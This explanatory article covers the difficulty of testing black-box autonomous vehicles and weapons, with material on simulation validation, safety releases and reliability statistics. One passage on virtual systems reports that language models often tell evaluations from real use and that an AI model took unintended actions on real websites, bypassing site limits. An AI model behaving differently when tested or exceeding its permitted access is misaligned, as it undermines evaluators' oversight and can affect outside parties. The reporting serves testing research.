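# The catch-22 of testing black-box autonomous vehicles and weapons: live tests need a model, and the model needs live tests

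## Autonomous systems, test ranges and the models testers rely on

An embedded autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without continuous human control. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, underwater drones that survey harbours on their own, and gun turrets that pick their own targets. Before an army or a company uses such a machine near people, somebody has to find out how it will behave, which in practice takes a mix of computer simulation and live tests. A live test is a trial of the real machine in a real place. Armed forces hold many of their live tests on test ranges, which are areas of land, water or airspace that they can close to everyone else.

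The methods are old and mostly work, but they run into trouble with machines whose decisions come from software that testers cannot interpret. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, calls the worst of these problems a catch-22. Testers need live trials to learn what a simulation must contain, but nobody will permit the live trials until the testers have a credible simulation.

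### Three kinds of decision

People in the field disagree about what counts as autonomous or as artificial intelligence (AI). When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked procurement programmes whether they involved AI, none reported that they did, but the Center itself counted several hundred. Porter and colleagues, who report this, acknowledge that budgets and politics may explain part of the discrepancy. They avoid the dispute over definitions by asking what a machine decides within a particular task. They define a decision as any selection among alternatives, without implying awareness.

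Borrowing from a theory of problem-solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972, they separate three kinds:

- **What goal to pursue.** A car settles on turning left at the next street, or on keeping clear of pedestrians. Porter and colleagues call these "should" decisions, and the capacity to make them executive autonomy.
- **What the situation is.** A camera system turns the angle of someone's gaze into a yes or no on whether that person is looking at it. These are "is" decisions, or perceptual autonomy.
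- **What to do next.** An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold an altitude that somebody else chose. These are "what next" decisions, or procedural autonomy.

One machine can make some of these decisions and leave others to people. For example, a human might order a robot to clear a minefield. The robot picks its path and judges which objects are mines, and a human then decides whether to disarm each one, perhaps because the robot cannot estimate what an explosion would damage.

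What testers need to measure depends on the kind of decision. They can check whether an autopilot holds its altitude, and Porter and colleagues think the military already knows how to test that sort of thing. For an "is" decision, testers also need a record of what the situation was. For a "should" decision, somebody has to work out what a sensible goal would have been, which even experts may dispute. The three kinds are not ranked by danger, since a weapon that chooses no goals of its own can still mistake a bus for a tank.

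By this definition, an ordinary pressure mine is autonomous. No operator tells it when to explode, and the weight on its trigger determines whether it registers a target, which is an "is" decision. Yet a pressure mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, because its trigger is well understood. A tester can infer without a trial that the mine will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer and that fog and darkness will not affect it.

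A sentry robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close has nearly the same task as the mine, but testers need to know how it recognises an enemy, whether by uniform, weapon or movement, and how it judges distance. Until they do, they have little basis for applying the result of one trial to different circumstances.

Testers have a decision model for the mine but not for the robot. A decision model is an account of which information drives a system's decisions, good enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations. For example, anybody who knows that a shop's automatic door opens for movement can predict that it will open for a dog. The robot may instead be a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs testers can observe but whose way of deciding they do not know. Credit scoring is a black box to most people who apply for a loan. They know what they wrote on the form and see the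 score that comes back, but they have to guess how it was calculated.

So autonomy as such is not what makes a machine hard to test. The difficulty lies in not knowing what its decisions depend on.

### What aerodynamics does for a flight test

A machine nearly always has to work in more situations than testers can try. They therefore test it in some situations and generalise to the others, which requires a theory of which differences between situations affect its performance.

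For aircraft, aerodynamics supplies most of that theory. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the set of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. The test team can use aerodynamics to predict how performance changes with airspeed, air density, weight and the angle of the wing to the airflow, and can ignore irrelevant features such as paint colour. The team then flies a modest number of points near the edge of the envelope. If the aircraft behaves there as predicted, the team concludes that it is safe at the points in between and would fail further out, so they don't have to fly every combination or fly the aircraft until it breaks.

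Some doubt remains after such a programme. A gauge may be imprecise, a crew may fly a manoeuvre slightly wrong, or some influence may have gone unrecorded. Statisticians have good tools for doubts of this kind, and can calculate how far off an estimate between two test points might be. But these tools are reliable only if the team varied the right factors. Hardly anyone questions that for an aircraft's flight performance, but Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot be confident of it for a machine's decisions, and the usual error bars don't include this uncertainty.

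Another advantage of aerodynamics is that it carries over to the next aircraft, which will fly through the same air even though its wings will be different.

### Why decisions have no shared physics

Nothing comparable carries over between learned systems, because what Porter and colleagues call the "physics of decision making" can be totally different from one to the next.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can at least in principle read them. In machine learning, a developer adjusts the software automatically until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody ever writes the logic down. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) compares the result to a hunch, because there is no procedure to trace. Training the same design repeatedly on the same data may also produce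 different results, and the Department of Defense's manual for testing military systems that use AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells testers to allow for this. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

In an example from Porter and colleagues, a self-driving car is trained and tested in places where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as it does in many parts of the world because of a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. The car may come to rely on this rise, and it will appear to detect road edges perfectly well. On a mountain road with a drop at the side, it finds no rise, so it detects no edge and drives off the cliff. The car is still applying the same rule and has not malfunctioned, but the testers were wrong about what the rule was.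 Another thousand trials on streets with kerbs would only have made them more confident in their mistake.

Testers have less of this problem with human drivers and pilots, who think much as they do. Common sense is in effect a model that people use to predict one another's decisions. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have traditionally relied on common sense for safety as well, trusting trained operators not to do anything foolish on the range. An autonomous system takes over many of those routine judgements from the operator, and there is no good reason to expect its software to make them as a person would.

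In September 2025, the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing (testing done while a system is still being developed) issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Despite several years of attention to the problem, the guidebook still lists black-box components among the main difficulties because they lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It gives the example of a vehicle that stops whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. The guidebook also notes that such components may have no underlying physics model for predicting their outputs, so testers must rely on comprehensive trials of the whole system.

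Comprehensive testing would have to cover a very large number of conditions. The guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature and humidity to the angle of the sun. If each is divided into ten levels, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations, not counting terrain, traffic or an enemy. The Department estimates that all conditions and scenarios together number from billions to trillions.

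The missing physics concerns only the machine's decisions. Testers can still explore an autonomous aircraft's flight envelope in the old way, because the physics of flight still applies to it. Readable code also doesn't guarantee understanding. The Department of Defense concedes in the same guidebook that large conventional programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly, even when they contain no machine learning.

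### Simulations, and permission to believe them

If live trials are few and the conditions number in the billions, simulation is the obvious way to make up the difference. To see all of an autonomous system's decisions, testers need a behavioural simulation, a simulated world in which the system's real decision software can sense, act and change what it senses next. Playing recorded camera footage to a drone's software would show testers what it recognises, but a real drone that cannot make out an object may fly round it to get a better view, and the footage would not change in response.

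The word "model" now has several meanings, which the literature does not always distinguish. A decision model describes the machine. A simulation relies on models of the machine's surroundings, such as the ground, the weather and the way light falls on a wet road. Machine-learning engineers use the word for the trained software itself, which is the thing under test.

Any model of the surroundings leaves things out, so someone has to check whether it leaves out anything important. Validation means showing that a model or simulation matches reality closely enough for a stated use. A person can validate a street map by walking around town with it, and may find it good enough for locating a café but useless for locating a water main. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) likewise ties accuracy to the "specific intended use".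 It distinguishes validation from verification, which means checking only whether the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, so a simulation can pass verification and still be unrealistic.

Accreditation is the official decision that a model or simulation may be used for a stated purpose. The Department requires it for each specific use, so a simulation accredited for estimating a vehicle's fuel consumption would need separate accreditation for estimating how well the vehicle spots pedestrians.

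The phrase "closely enough for a stated use" is hard to apply to a black box. Whether a simulated road needs accurate kerbs depends on whether the car's software uses kerbs to drive, and testers can't look inside the software to find out.

### Who takes part in a test, and what each needs to know

The developer builds the machine and wants to find and fix its faults. The developer also knows the most about how the machine works and what might go wrong. Under the U.S. Army's safety regulation, *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*, the developing agency sets out that knowledge in a safety assessment before a test, giving its judgement of the hazards and the precautions to take.

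The independent tester works for the government and has to report where the machine performs well and badly across its operating conditions. This requires a decision model or, failing that, a great deal of data. Testers do not always get either. Porter and colleagues write that the programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, and refused to let them attach instruments, to protect their algorithms. A system that its developers understand can therefore be a black box to the testers who must vouch for it. The Department of Defense also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune a system to it.

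A range safety office doesn't need to know whether a machine works well, only what harm it could do, to whom, and what would stop it. Its decisions depend on the safety release, the formal statement of the conditions under which a system may be tested or used around people. In the US Army, the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) issues these releases. The questions in ATEC's *Safety Verification*, an older web page for programme managers, cover the hazards, the users and their training, and the weather and terrain. A developer can answer them for a truck or a radio from the design and a few measurements, but the hazards of a machine that chooses its own movements depend partly on what it will decide to do.

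Somebody must then accept the remaining risk. The Army regulation reserves this decision for Army leadership, and the rank required depends on the size and duration of the risk. At a field experiment, the commander of the unit trying out the equipment may weigh the risk. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, describes the release as a critical input to that commander's own assessment. The commander needs an honest estimate of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, to compare with what the trial might teach, but doesn't need the details of a neural network.

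With ordinary equipment, a competent operator is the last safeguard. The Department of Defense observes in its 2025 guidebook that without the operator's continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts to the designer, the developer and the tester, who may often have to test before they fully understand the risks.

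## The argument that neither the model nor the live test can come first

Porter and colleagues reach the catch-22 while discussing how testers could obtain a decision model for a black box. They make the argument in about a paragraph and leave some of its steps unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Testers cannot try a machine in all its operating conditions, so they have to generalise from the conditions they did try. To generalise, they need a decision model.
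2. Suppose the machine is fully autonomous, meaning that it sets its own goals, judges the situation and chooses its next action. Testers who cannot read its software can then obtain a decision model only by observing the machine somewhere it can make all of those decisions.
3. For a machine in the physical world, that means either a behavioural simulation or a live test.
4. Before testers can rely on a simulation, they have to validate it, and for that they must know which features of the world matter to the machine's decisions.
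5. If the machine is a black box, those features are exactly what the testers are trying to find out.
6. Before a range allows a live test, it wants evidence that the machine is safe to run there.

The testers therefore can't start with the simulation, because they would need the decision model to validate it. They can't start with the live test either, because they have no credible simulation results to give the test range.

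### How well the steps hold up

Few people dispute that exhaustive testing is infeasible, but testers' need for a decision model is a matter of degree. Porter and colleagues point out that the less testers understand a system, the less far they can extrapolate from one condition to another, and the more data they need. Even a crude model lets them extrapolate between similar conditions. If a delivery robot works at 10°C and at 20°C, it will probably work at 15°C, but those results give little reason to expect it to work in snow.

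Testers could also manage without a decision model by drawing trials at random from real use and estimating the machine's overall failure rate. But an army can't draw a sample from a war that hasn't started, and a commander can't tell from an overall failure rate which places to avoid.

The requirement that the machine be able to make all its decisions applies only to machines that act. The argument doesn't cover software that only labels photographs, because testers can run it on real photographs from past missions. Such photographs wouldn't be enough to test a machine that moves around.

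Testers usually know which sensors a machine carries, and this shortens the list of features a simulation has to reproduce. A car with no microphone can't react to the sound of sirens, for example, so its simulation can leave that sound out. The list doesn't get much shorter for a car with a camera, because the camera takes in a million or more pixel values at once and the software may have come to rely on almost any pattern among them.

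The last step, about permission for live tests, has a gap. Porter and colleagues object that gathering the data live would be "prohibitively expensive" and that it leaves open how anyone would certify the machine as safe for the range. The second objection makes the argument circular only if evidence of safety has to come from a validated simulation or a decision model. They don't argue that it must, and often it needn't. A fence, a small battery and an empty field can provide a good deal of assurance. A forty-kilogram robot that can't exceed walking pace will not hurt anyone two kilometres away, whatever its software does. The same reasoning gives much less assurance about an armed aircraft, because it can fly over the fence.

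The severity of the catch-22 therefore depends on the machine as well as on how little the testers know about it. The problem is mild for a small, slow machine and severe for one whose worst possible decision would endanger people outside the test range.

### The road edge in a simulated town

Testers can't just build a simulation, because they may not know what the car depends on. For example, they might want to try a car in a simulated town before letting it onto a street, without knowing that it finds the edge of the road by a rise in the ground.

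Programmers building a simulation might save effort by drawing the kerbs as grey stripes on flat ground. The simulated car would detect no rise and drive along the pavement, even though the real car would have no trouble on the real street. The testers would have no way to tell whether the car or the simulation was at fault.

Suppose the programmers are more careful and survey the real streets to the nearest centimetre. The simulated car stays on the road every time, and the testers find that the simulated kerbs match the real ones. Perhaps they even get permission to drive the car down a few of the surveyed streets, where it behaves as it did in the simulation. They conclude that the simulation is realistic and the car is good at finding road edges.

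They are right on both counts about driving in that town, but these results are unreliable for driving in the mountains. Neither the simulation nor the streets that the testers used to validate it had cliffs, so the car passes without anyone learning what it does when it reaches one.

Anyone who planned to use a car in the mountains would probably think to test it on a mountain road. The car is a hypothetical example from Porter and colleagues, and its flaw is easy to see because they reveal it at the start. A real machine might depend on something that nobody would think to vary, such as the direction of the shadows at the hour when the developers usually filmed. Testers must suspect that a feature matters before they can deliberately vary it, and if they are right, they already know part of the decision model.

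When a machine's behaviour changes unexpectedly, Porter and colleagues want testers to ask whether it is using the right information badly or using different information. On streets with kerbs, the edge of the road and the rise in the ground always occur together, so a car that detects edges and a car that detects rises will behave identically. To tell the cars apart, testers need a place that has only one of these features.

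A cliff is such a place, but so is a flat car park next to a lawn, where the worst outcome is tyre tracks in the grass. Once testers suspect the rise, they can check it live, cheaply and with little danger. Getting permission for that trial would be easy, but thinking of it is hard. Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for any behaviour they failed to predict, not only bad behaviour. If the car does unexpectedly well on a farm track, that also shows the testers that their idea of how it works is wrong.

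### The exemption for purely virtual systems

Porter and colleagues exempt systems that exist only in software, such as video game bots and AI for cyber operations, because a computer can simulate a valid live test for them.

This is clearly true of a game bot. The game is itself a program, so testers can run the same program that the players will use. They don't have to know which features of the game the bot relies on, because the program includes all of them, and if the bot makes a mistake, it only loses the game. The exemption therefore requires that testers can copy the system's world exactly and that the system can do no harm in the copy. Cyber operations are a more doubtful case. Testers can build their own network to attack or defend, but they may know little about an enemy's network or how the people who run it will respond.

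The exemption looks weaker still in 2026 for AI agents that work on the open internet, which nobody can copy in full. The language models behind them can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of both. Given one of each at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested acted much as they otherwise would. Testing on the real internet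 avoids the problem of realism but can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also calls constructing evaluations that represent real use an open research problem. The exemption still holds for a chess program, but the developer of a web agent now faces much the same choice as the developer of a robot.

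### Logic, cost or permission

People use "catch-22" both for rules that nobody can satisfy and for situations that are merely very awkward. Porter and colleagues don't say which they mean, but they give two clues. They say the catch-22 exists "under current technological limitations". They also report a consensus, as of 2020, that testers will use behavioural simulations to get limited safety releases, which permit live tests under restrictions.

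Both remarks make sense only if the argument isn't a strict logical circle, because better technology can't resolve a contradiction, and in a strict circle nobody could obtain even a limited release. Testers can begin because they validate a simulation for a stated use, and some uses are much less demanding than others. A simulation may be too crude to show whether a vehicle can find the edge of any road in the world, but still good enough to show that the vehicle will stop within thirty metres on a particular concrete pad. Live runs on the pad then provide data for improving the simulation, and the improved simulation may justify a slightly wider release, and so on. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook likewise recommends iterative testing that combines simulation with live trials, so it doesn't require either to be finished before the other begins.

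A weakness of starting this way is that each release tends to cover conditions much like those the testers have already tried. The car could go through twenty rounds of simulation and live testing on streets with kerbs, with each round agreeing with the last, and never meet a road edge without a kerb. Each time the testers widen the conditions, somebody has to judge whether the new ones differ from the old in a way that affects how the machine behaves. For a black box, that is the original question again, though on a smaller scale and with more data.

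The argument can also be about how much time and labour testing takes. This fits the phrase about technological limitations, since technology changes how much testing is practical. A range that ran one live trial a minute, day and night, would need about nineteen thousand years to get through the ten billion combinations of weather. If a simulated run also takes a minute, ten thousand computers could do it in about two years. Interpreting machine-learning software may also come to take less labour. When Porter and colleagues were writing, working out what each part of a neural network responds to was extremely labour-intensive and had mixed success.

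But the ten thousand computers would only work through the ten weather factors on the guidebook's list. If the machine's decisions also depend on something not on the list, such as the height of the ground beside the road, the testers won't know it even after two years. More money would pay for more trials and finer detail, which would improve the odds of finding something unexpected, but testers wouldn't know when the simulation was complete enough. A lack of money also doesn't explain the limited safety releases, because a range with an unlimited budget would still have to decide what to allow on its land.

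That decision suggests a third reading of the catch-22, that it is mainly about who may accept a risk. According to a page from the Naval Postgraduate School, authorities need enough justified confidence in a system to be willing to permit its use, and at present they can either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or stay within the limits of the available evidence. Limited releases are a compromise between the two. The official only has to believe that the machine can't do much damage within the restrictions, not that it decides well.

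The way defence organisations divide the work may make officials too cautious. The Institute for Defense Analyses observes that defence safety bodies act essentially as certifiers, and that their work is poorly integrated with system development and the other goals of testing. An official in such a body would presumably take some of the blame for an accident but get little credit for what the testers learned from a successful trial. The commander of a unit that needs the machine might reasonably accept a risk that this official would refuse.

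Civilian practice also suggests that permission matters. Companies have put fleets of self-driving cars on public highways, but Porter and colleagues say in a footnote that this is "not really an option for military systems". They don't explain why. One reason is probably that an army might own only a dozen prototypes, while a carmaker has thousands of cars on the road. People may also tolerate a self-driving car with someone at the wheel more readily than an experimental gun turret.

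An official can't meaningfully accept a risk without some idea of how large it is, and for a black box in new conditions there may be no sound basis for an estimate. Porter and colleagues warn that routinely accepting unknown risks would get soldiers killed. An official can still cap the risk by limiting the machine's speed, its weapons or the area it operates in. Tighter limits make the trial easier to approve, but the trial then reveals less about how the machine would behave without them.

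The limited releases fit the permission reading best, and the remark about technology fits the cost reading best. The two problems also aggravate each other. Testers with unlimited money but no permission would build enormous simulations that nobody had checked against a live run, while testers with permission but no money would get only a handful of trials. With plenty of both, they could eventually learn a good deal about a black box from experience alone, so the circle is not a logical one.

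### Which step each way out weakens

Engineers and testers have several ways of getting round the problem, and each works against a particular step in the argument.

| Way out | Step it weakens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Looking inside the system | Testers don't know which features matter | They trace how the software turns sensor readings into decisions, and learn what a simulation must contain |
| Simulating one real site in detail | Testers must know which features matter before they can validate a simulation | They copy everything they can measure at the site, whether or not it matters |
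| Checking a simulation against a few live runs | Testers must validate a simulation before they can rely on it | They measure how far it departs from reality in a few places and rely on it only to that extent |
| Safety overrides | A range wants evidence that the machine is safe | The evidence concerns a separate, simpler mechanism that takes control or ends the test when the machine is about to cross a set limit |
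| Slow live testing | A range wants evidence that the machine is safe | Somebody accepts a small risk at each step, and the results help to justify the next step |
| Large fleets on public roads | Testers cannot try enough conditions | Many vehicles gather experience at once in the places where people will use them |
| Limited fielding | Testers can observe risky decisions only in a simulation or a dangerous live test | The machine does a low-risk job for real and records shadow decisions, which are riskier choices that it may not carry out |

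These approaches are easy to combine. For instance, a team might simulate its own test range in detail, fit the vehicle with an override that cuts the engine at the range's boundary, and then begin slow live tests on the range. The simulation and the override would help the team get its first safety release but would do little to show how the vehicle behaves on different terrain.

Of the approaches in the table, only looking inside the system directly shows testers how it decides. The others can be used without looking inside, so their usefulness depends on what testers can infer from the system's behaviour alone.

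## What trials of a closed system can prove

Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied what testers can learn about a machine if they can run as many trials as they like but cannot look inside it. Working with devices much simpler than robots, they found that trials alone are never enough to determine how a device works. Testers also need to know something about the inside of the device or about how closely the trials resemble real use.

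### Moore's theorem

The mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* in 1956. A sequential machine has a limited number of internal states. Each input may move it to another state, and it produces an output that depends on the input and on the state it was in. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A push lets someone through only when the turnstile is unlocked.

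Moore asked what a person could learn by feeding inputs into such a machine and noting the outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. Suppose a tester has put a turnstile through a thousand coins and pushes. Another turnstile could count its inputs, behave just like the first for a thousand of them, and then jam. The tester's records would fit both turnstiles. If the tester carries on to two thousand, the records still fit a turnstile that jams at 2,001. Testing several identical copies doesn't help either, because they could all be built to jam at a point beyond the longest test.

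Programmers can build something like this turnstile by accident. A program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of numbers after 49.7 days and starts again from zero. If a patrol robot runs such a program and testers switch it off every night, they will never see what it does when the numbers run out.

Machines that can't undo some of their transitions are even harder to learn about. If a sequence of pushes blows a fuse in the turnstile, the tester learns how it behaves with a blown fuse but can't go back and try a different sequence. Robots have many transitions like this, such as overheating their brakes, falling into ditches and setting off mines. A munition that destroys itself allows one complete run per copy, so an army with a dozen prototypes will see a dozen runs. Software that keeps learning during use may also never return to an earlier state, unless its developers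 saved a copy.

### Certainty for a machine of known size

The rogue turnstile needs extra states to count. A turnstile with at most five states can't count to a thousand, so if the tester knows that the turnstile has no more than five, a long enough experiment will rule out every alternative.

Engineers use this idea to check whether a device matches its design. They want a set of tests that every matching device passes in full and every other device fails at least once. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) calls this a complete test suite. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 published a way to build such suites for devices with a known maximum number of states.

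Roughly, the tester brings the device to each state in the design, tries each input there, and then applies further inputs to confirm that the device moved to the right state. This is enough if the device has no other states. If it might have five more, it might reach them only after a particular sequence of inputs, so the tester also has to try every sequence of the length needed to expose them.

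Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, give the cost of the method. If the design has k states, the device has at most m states, and there are a possible inputs, the number of steps is on the order of

k² × m × a^(m − k + 1).

For a design with 10 states and 4 possible inputs, the formula gives the following figures. They are only orders of magnitude, because the formula leaves out constant factors.

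| Most states the device could have | Steps | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | about an hour |
| 12 | 76,800 | about 21 hours |
| 15 | 6.1 million | about 71 days |
| 20 | 8.4 billion | about 266 years |

Only the tester's uncertainty about the device changes from row to row. Each additional state that the tester can't rule out multiplies the work by slightly more than four.

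A computer's memory is finite, so its number of states always has a limit. But a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8,192 states, which is far too many for the formula to be useful. Testers need a much lower limit, and they usually get it by reading the code. In an example from Eder and colleagues, a freight train's controller has a small module that brakes the train when there is an obstacle. The engineers analyse the module's code to find out how many control states it has. They also find from the conditions in the code that the train's speed matters only in whether it is above zero. That reduces all possible speeds to two inputs, and three short tests are enough for a complete suite.

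So the guarantee depends on looking inside the system. Eder and colleagues also limit the method to modules, because models of a whole autonomous system are usually too large for it. A camera with a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, can produce 256^1,000,000 different images, so even software with no memory, which judges each image separately, would be impossible to test completely.

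### Checking a black box without a design

Testers of a black box often have no design to compare it with and may only want to check one property, for example that a gun turret never fires while its safety catch is on. Peled and colleagues call this black-box checking.

In this method, a program runs experiments on the box and guesses its internal structure. It then searches the guess for a way to violate the property. If it finds one, it tries the same inputs on the real box. If the box misbehaves, the tester has found a real fault; otherwise, the program uses the result to improve its guess. If the guess contains no violation, the program runs a complete test suite to look for differences between the guess and the box, allowing for more and more hidden states until it reaches the limit.

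The worst case is a device that works like a combination lock, with one fault that appears only after one particular sequence of inputs. If it has 15 states and 4 buttons, the combination is 14 presses long and there are about 268 million possibilities. The tester may have to try nearly all of them. But a tester who is told the combination needs only 14 presses to reach the faulty state and a few more to confirm the fault. The car's reliance on a rise at the edge of the road was also hard to guess but easy to check.

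Peled and colleagues describe combination locks as pathological. They show that for almost all machines whose connections are chosen at random, a much shorter test finds a fault if there is one. But a tester who finds no fault still has to do the exponential search to be certain that the machine isn't one of the exceptions. Black-box checking is therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none.

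According to Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, combining learning, testing and checking has exposed bugs in major network protocols and helped engineers restructure embedded controller software. In *Model Learning*, Vaandrager calls a learned model an excellent and fairly cheap substitute when engineers have no usable model of a system's internals. Protocols suit the method well because they exchange a limited set of messages and a tester can restart them quickly.

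The method doesn't suit robots nearly as well. Peled and colleagues assume that the tester knows every possible input, can always return the box to its starting state, and will get the same response whenever the box receives the same input in the same state. A tester can reload a robot's software but can't undo the wear on its tyres or restore the morning's light, and the robot's camera will never record exactly the same images on two runs down the same track.

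### Counting trials without a failure

Testers who can't have certainty can settle for a failure rate. They don't need to know anything about the machine's states for this.

Suppose the machine has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers have seen n trials and no failures, and they want to know how high p could be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would have given them less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

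(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the machine fails in at most about 1 trial in 100. To lower this limit to 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour and the range is open for eight hours a day, the trials will take roughly 3,700 days, or about fifteen working years. Ten identical robots tested at once could finish in a year and a half, if the range has room for them. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

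A computer could run 30,000 simulated trials much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their earlier work on software reliability in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges each result can recognise a failure. For a robot, another doubt is whether the simulated world is realistic.

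### What a test range does to the arithmetic

The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and test ranges tend to break all of them.

A team might run its robot over the same concrete pad forty times in one afternoon. The sun, the surface and the obstacles hardly change, so if the robot copes once, it will probably cope every time. These runs are not independent, and all forty may carry little more information than one. The team can make the trials more independent by spreading them over different days, places and layouts, but each trial then takes longer to set up.

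Trials have to resemble a random sample of the situations the machine will meet in use. Suppose 1 road in 100 has a drop at the side, and the car from the earlier example fails on every such road. The testers run 30,000 trials on streets with kerbs, see no failures, and calculate that the car fails at most once in 10,000 trials. Its real failure rate is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher. If they had instead drawn 300 roads at random from those the car would use, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of including one with a drop.

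Random sampling is valuable because it varies features that nobody has thought of. But a test range has only its own terrain, and its safety rules exclude many of the situations in which a failure would do the most harm. Running more trials there cannot make up for this. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, or even how to measure how demanding an environment is for software.

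**Frozen software.** The calculation applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If developers fix a fault found in a trial, the fix may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining a neural network is more drastic than fixing a line of code, because it can change the network's response to any input. If developers retrain a robot every month, testers can fit in about 180 hourly trials of each version, too few to support a claim that it fails less often than about 1 in 60 trials.

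In principle, testers can freeze the software and spread out their trials. They can do the least about the lack of representative conditions, because it comes from the test range itself.

### Very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 examined software that must almost never fail, such as an airliner's flight controls. Critical aircraft systems were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

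Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before it failed. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with ten thousand copies running continuously. A single failure would also be far too little data for a good estimate.

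Perhaps testers could extrapolate from how much a program improves with each bug that developers remove. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs with one bug removed, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 with six removed. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

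Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the rest are slow to appear. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

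Engineers often get reliable hardware by installing spares, and they might try the same with software by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. If three versions each failed once in a thousand runs, independently, two or more would fail together only about three times in a million. But an input that is difficult for one team's program tends to be difficult for the others too.

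Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester should believe after a period without failures. For a tester who starts with no particular opinion about the software, the probability that it will run for another t hours after running for t₀ hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without one, and a 1 in 10 chance of running another nine thousand. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

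Most military robots don't have to meet the standards of an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators, because sophisticated technology also protects people from the enemy. In their 2011 article, they deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. For a robot that is allowed to fail once in a hundred trials, 300 good trials are affordable but hard to get.

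### Starting with some knowledge

All these calculations assume the tester knows almost nothing about the machine, but real testers usually know more. They may have tested an earlier version, or may know that the developer has a good record.

Such knowledge helps, but often less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on each of its previous n projects. Somebody with no other information should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that is 9 in 10, which still leaves a 1 in 10 chance of failure. The estimate also depends on the next project being like the others, which is doubtful for a new kind of robot. In another of their examples, a tester wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is prepared to test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to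 believe before the test begins that the system has an even chance of running that long without failure.

Knowledge about the machine's parts can be more useful. In *Grey-Box Checking*, Elkind, Genest and colleagues consider systems in which some components are completely specified, so testers can concentrate on the others. For instance, testers might already understand an autonomous truck's engine and gearbox, and have to treat only its obstacle recognition as a black box.

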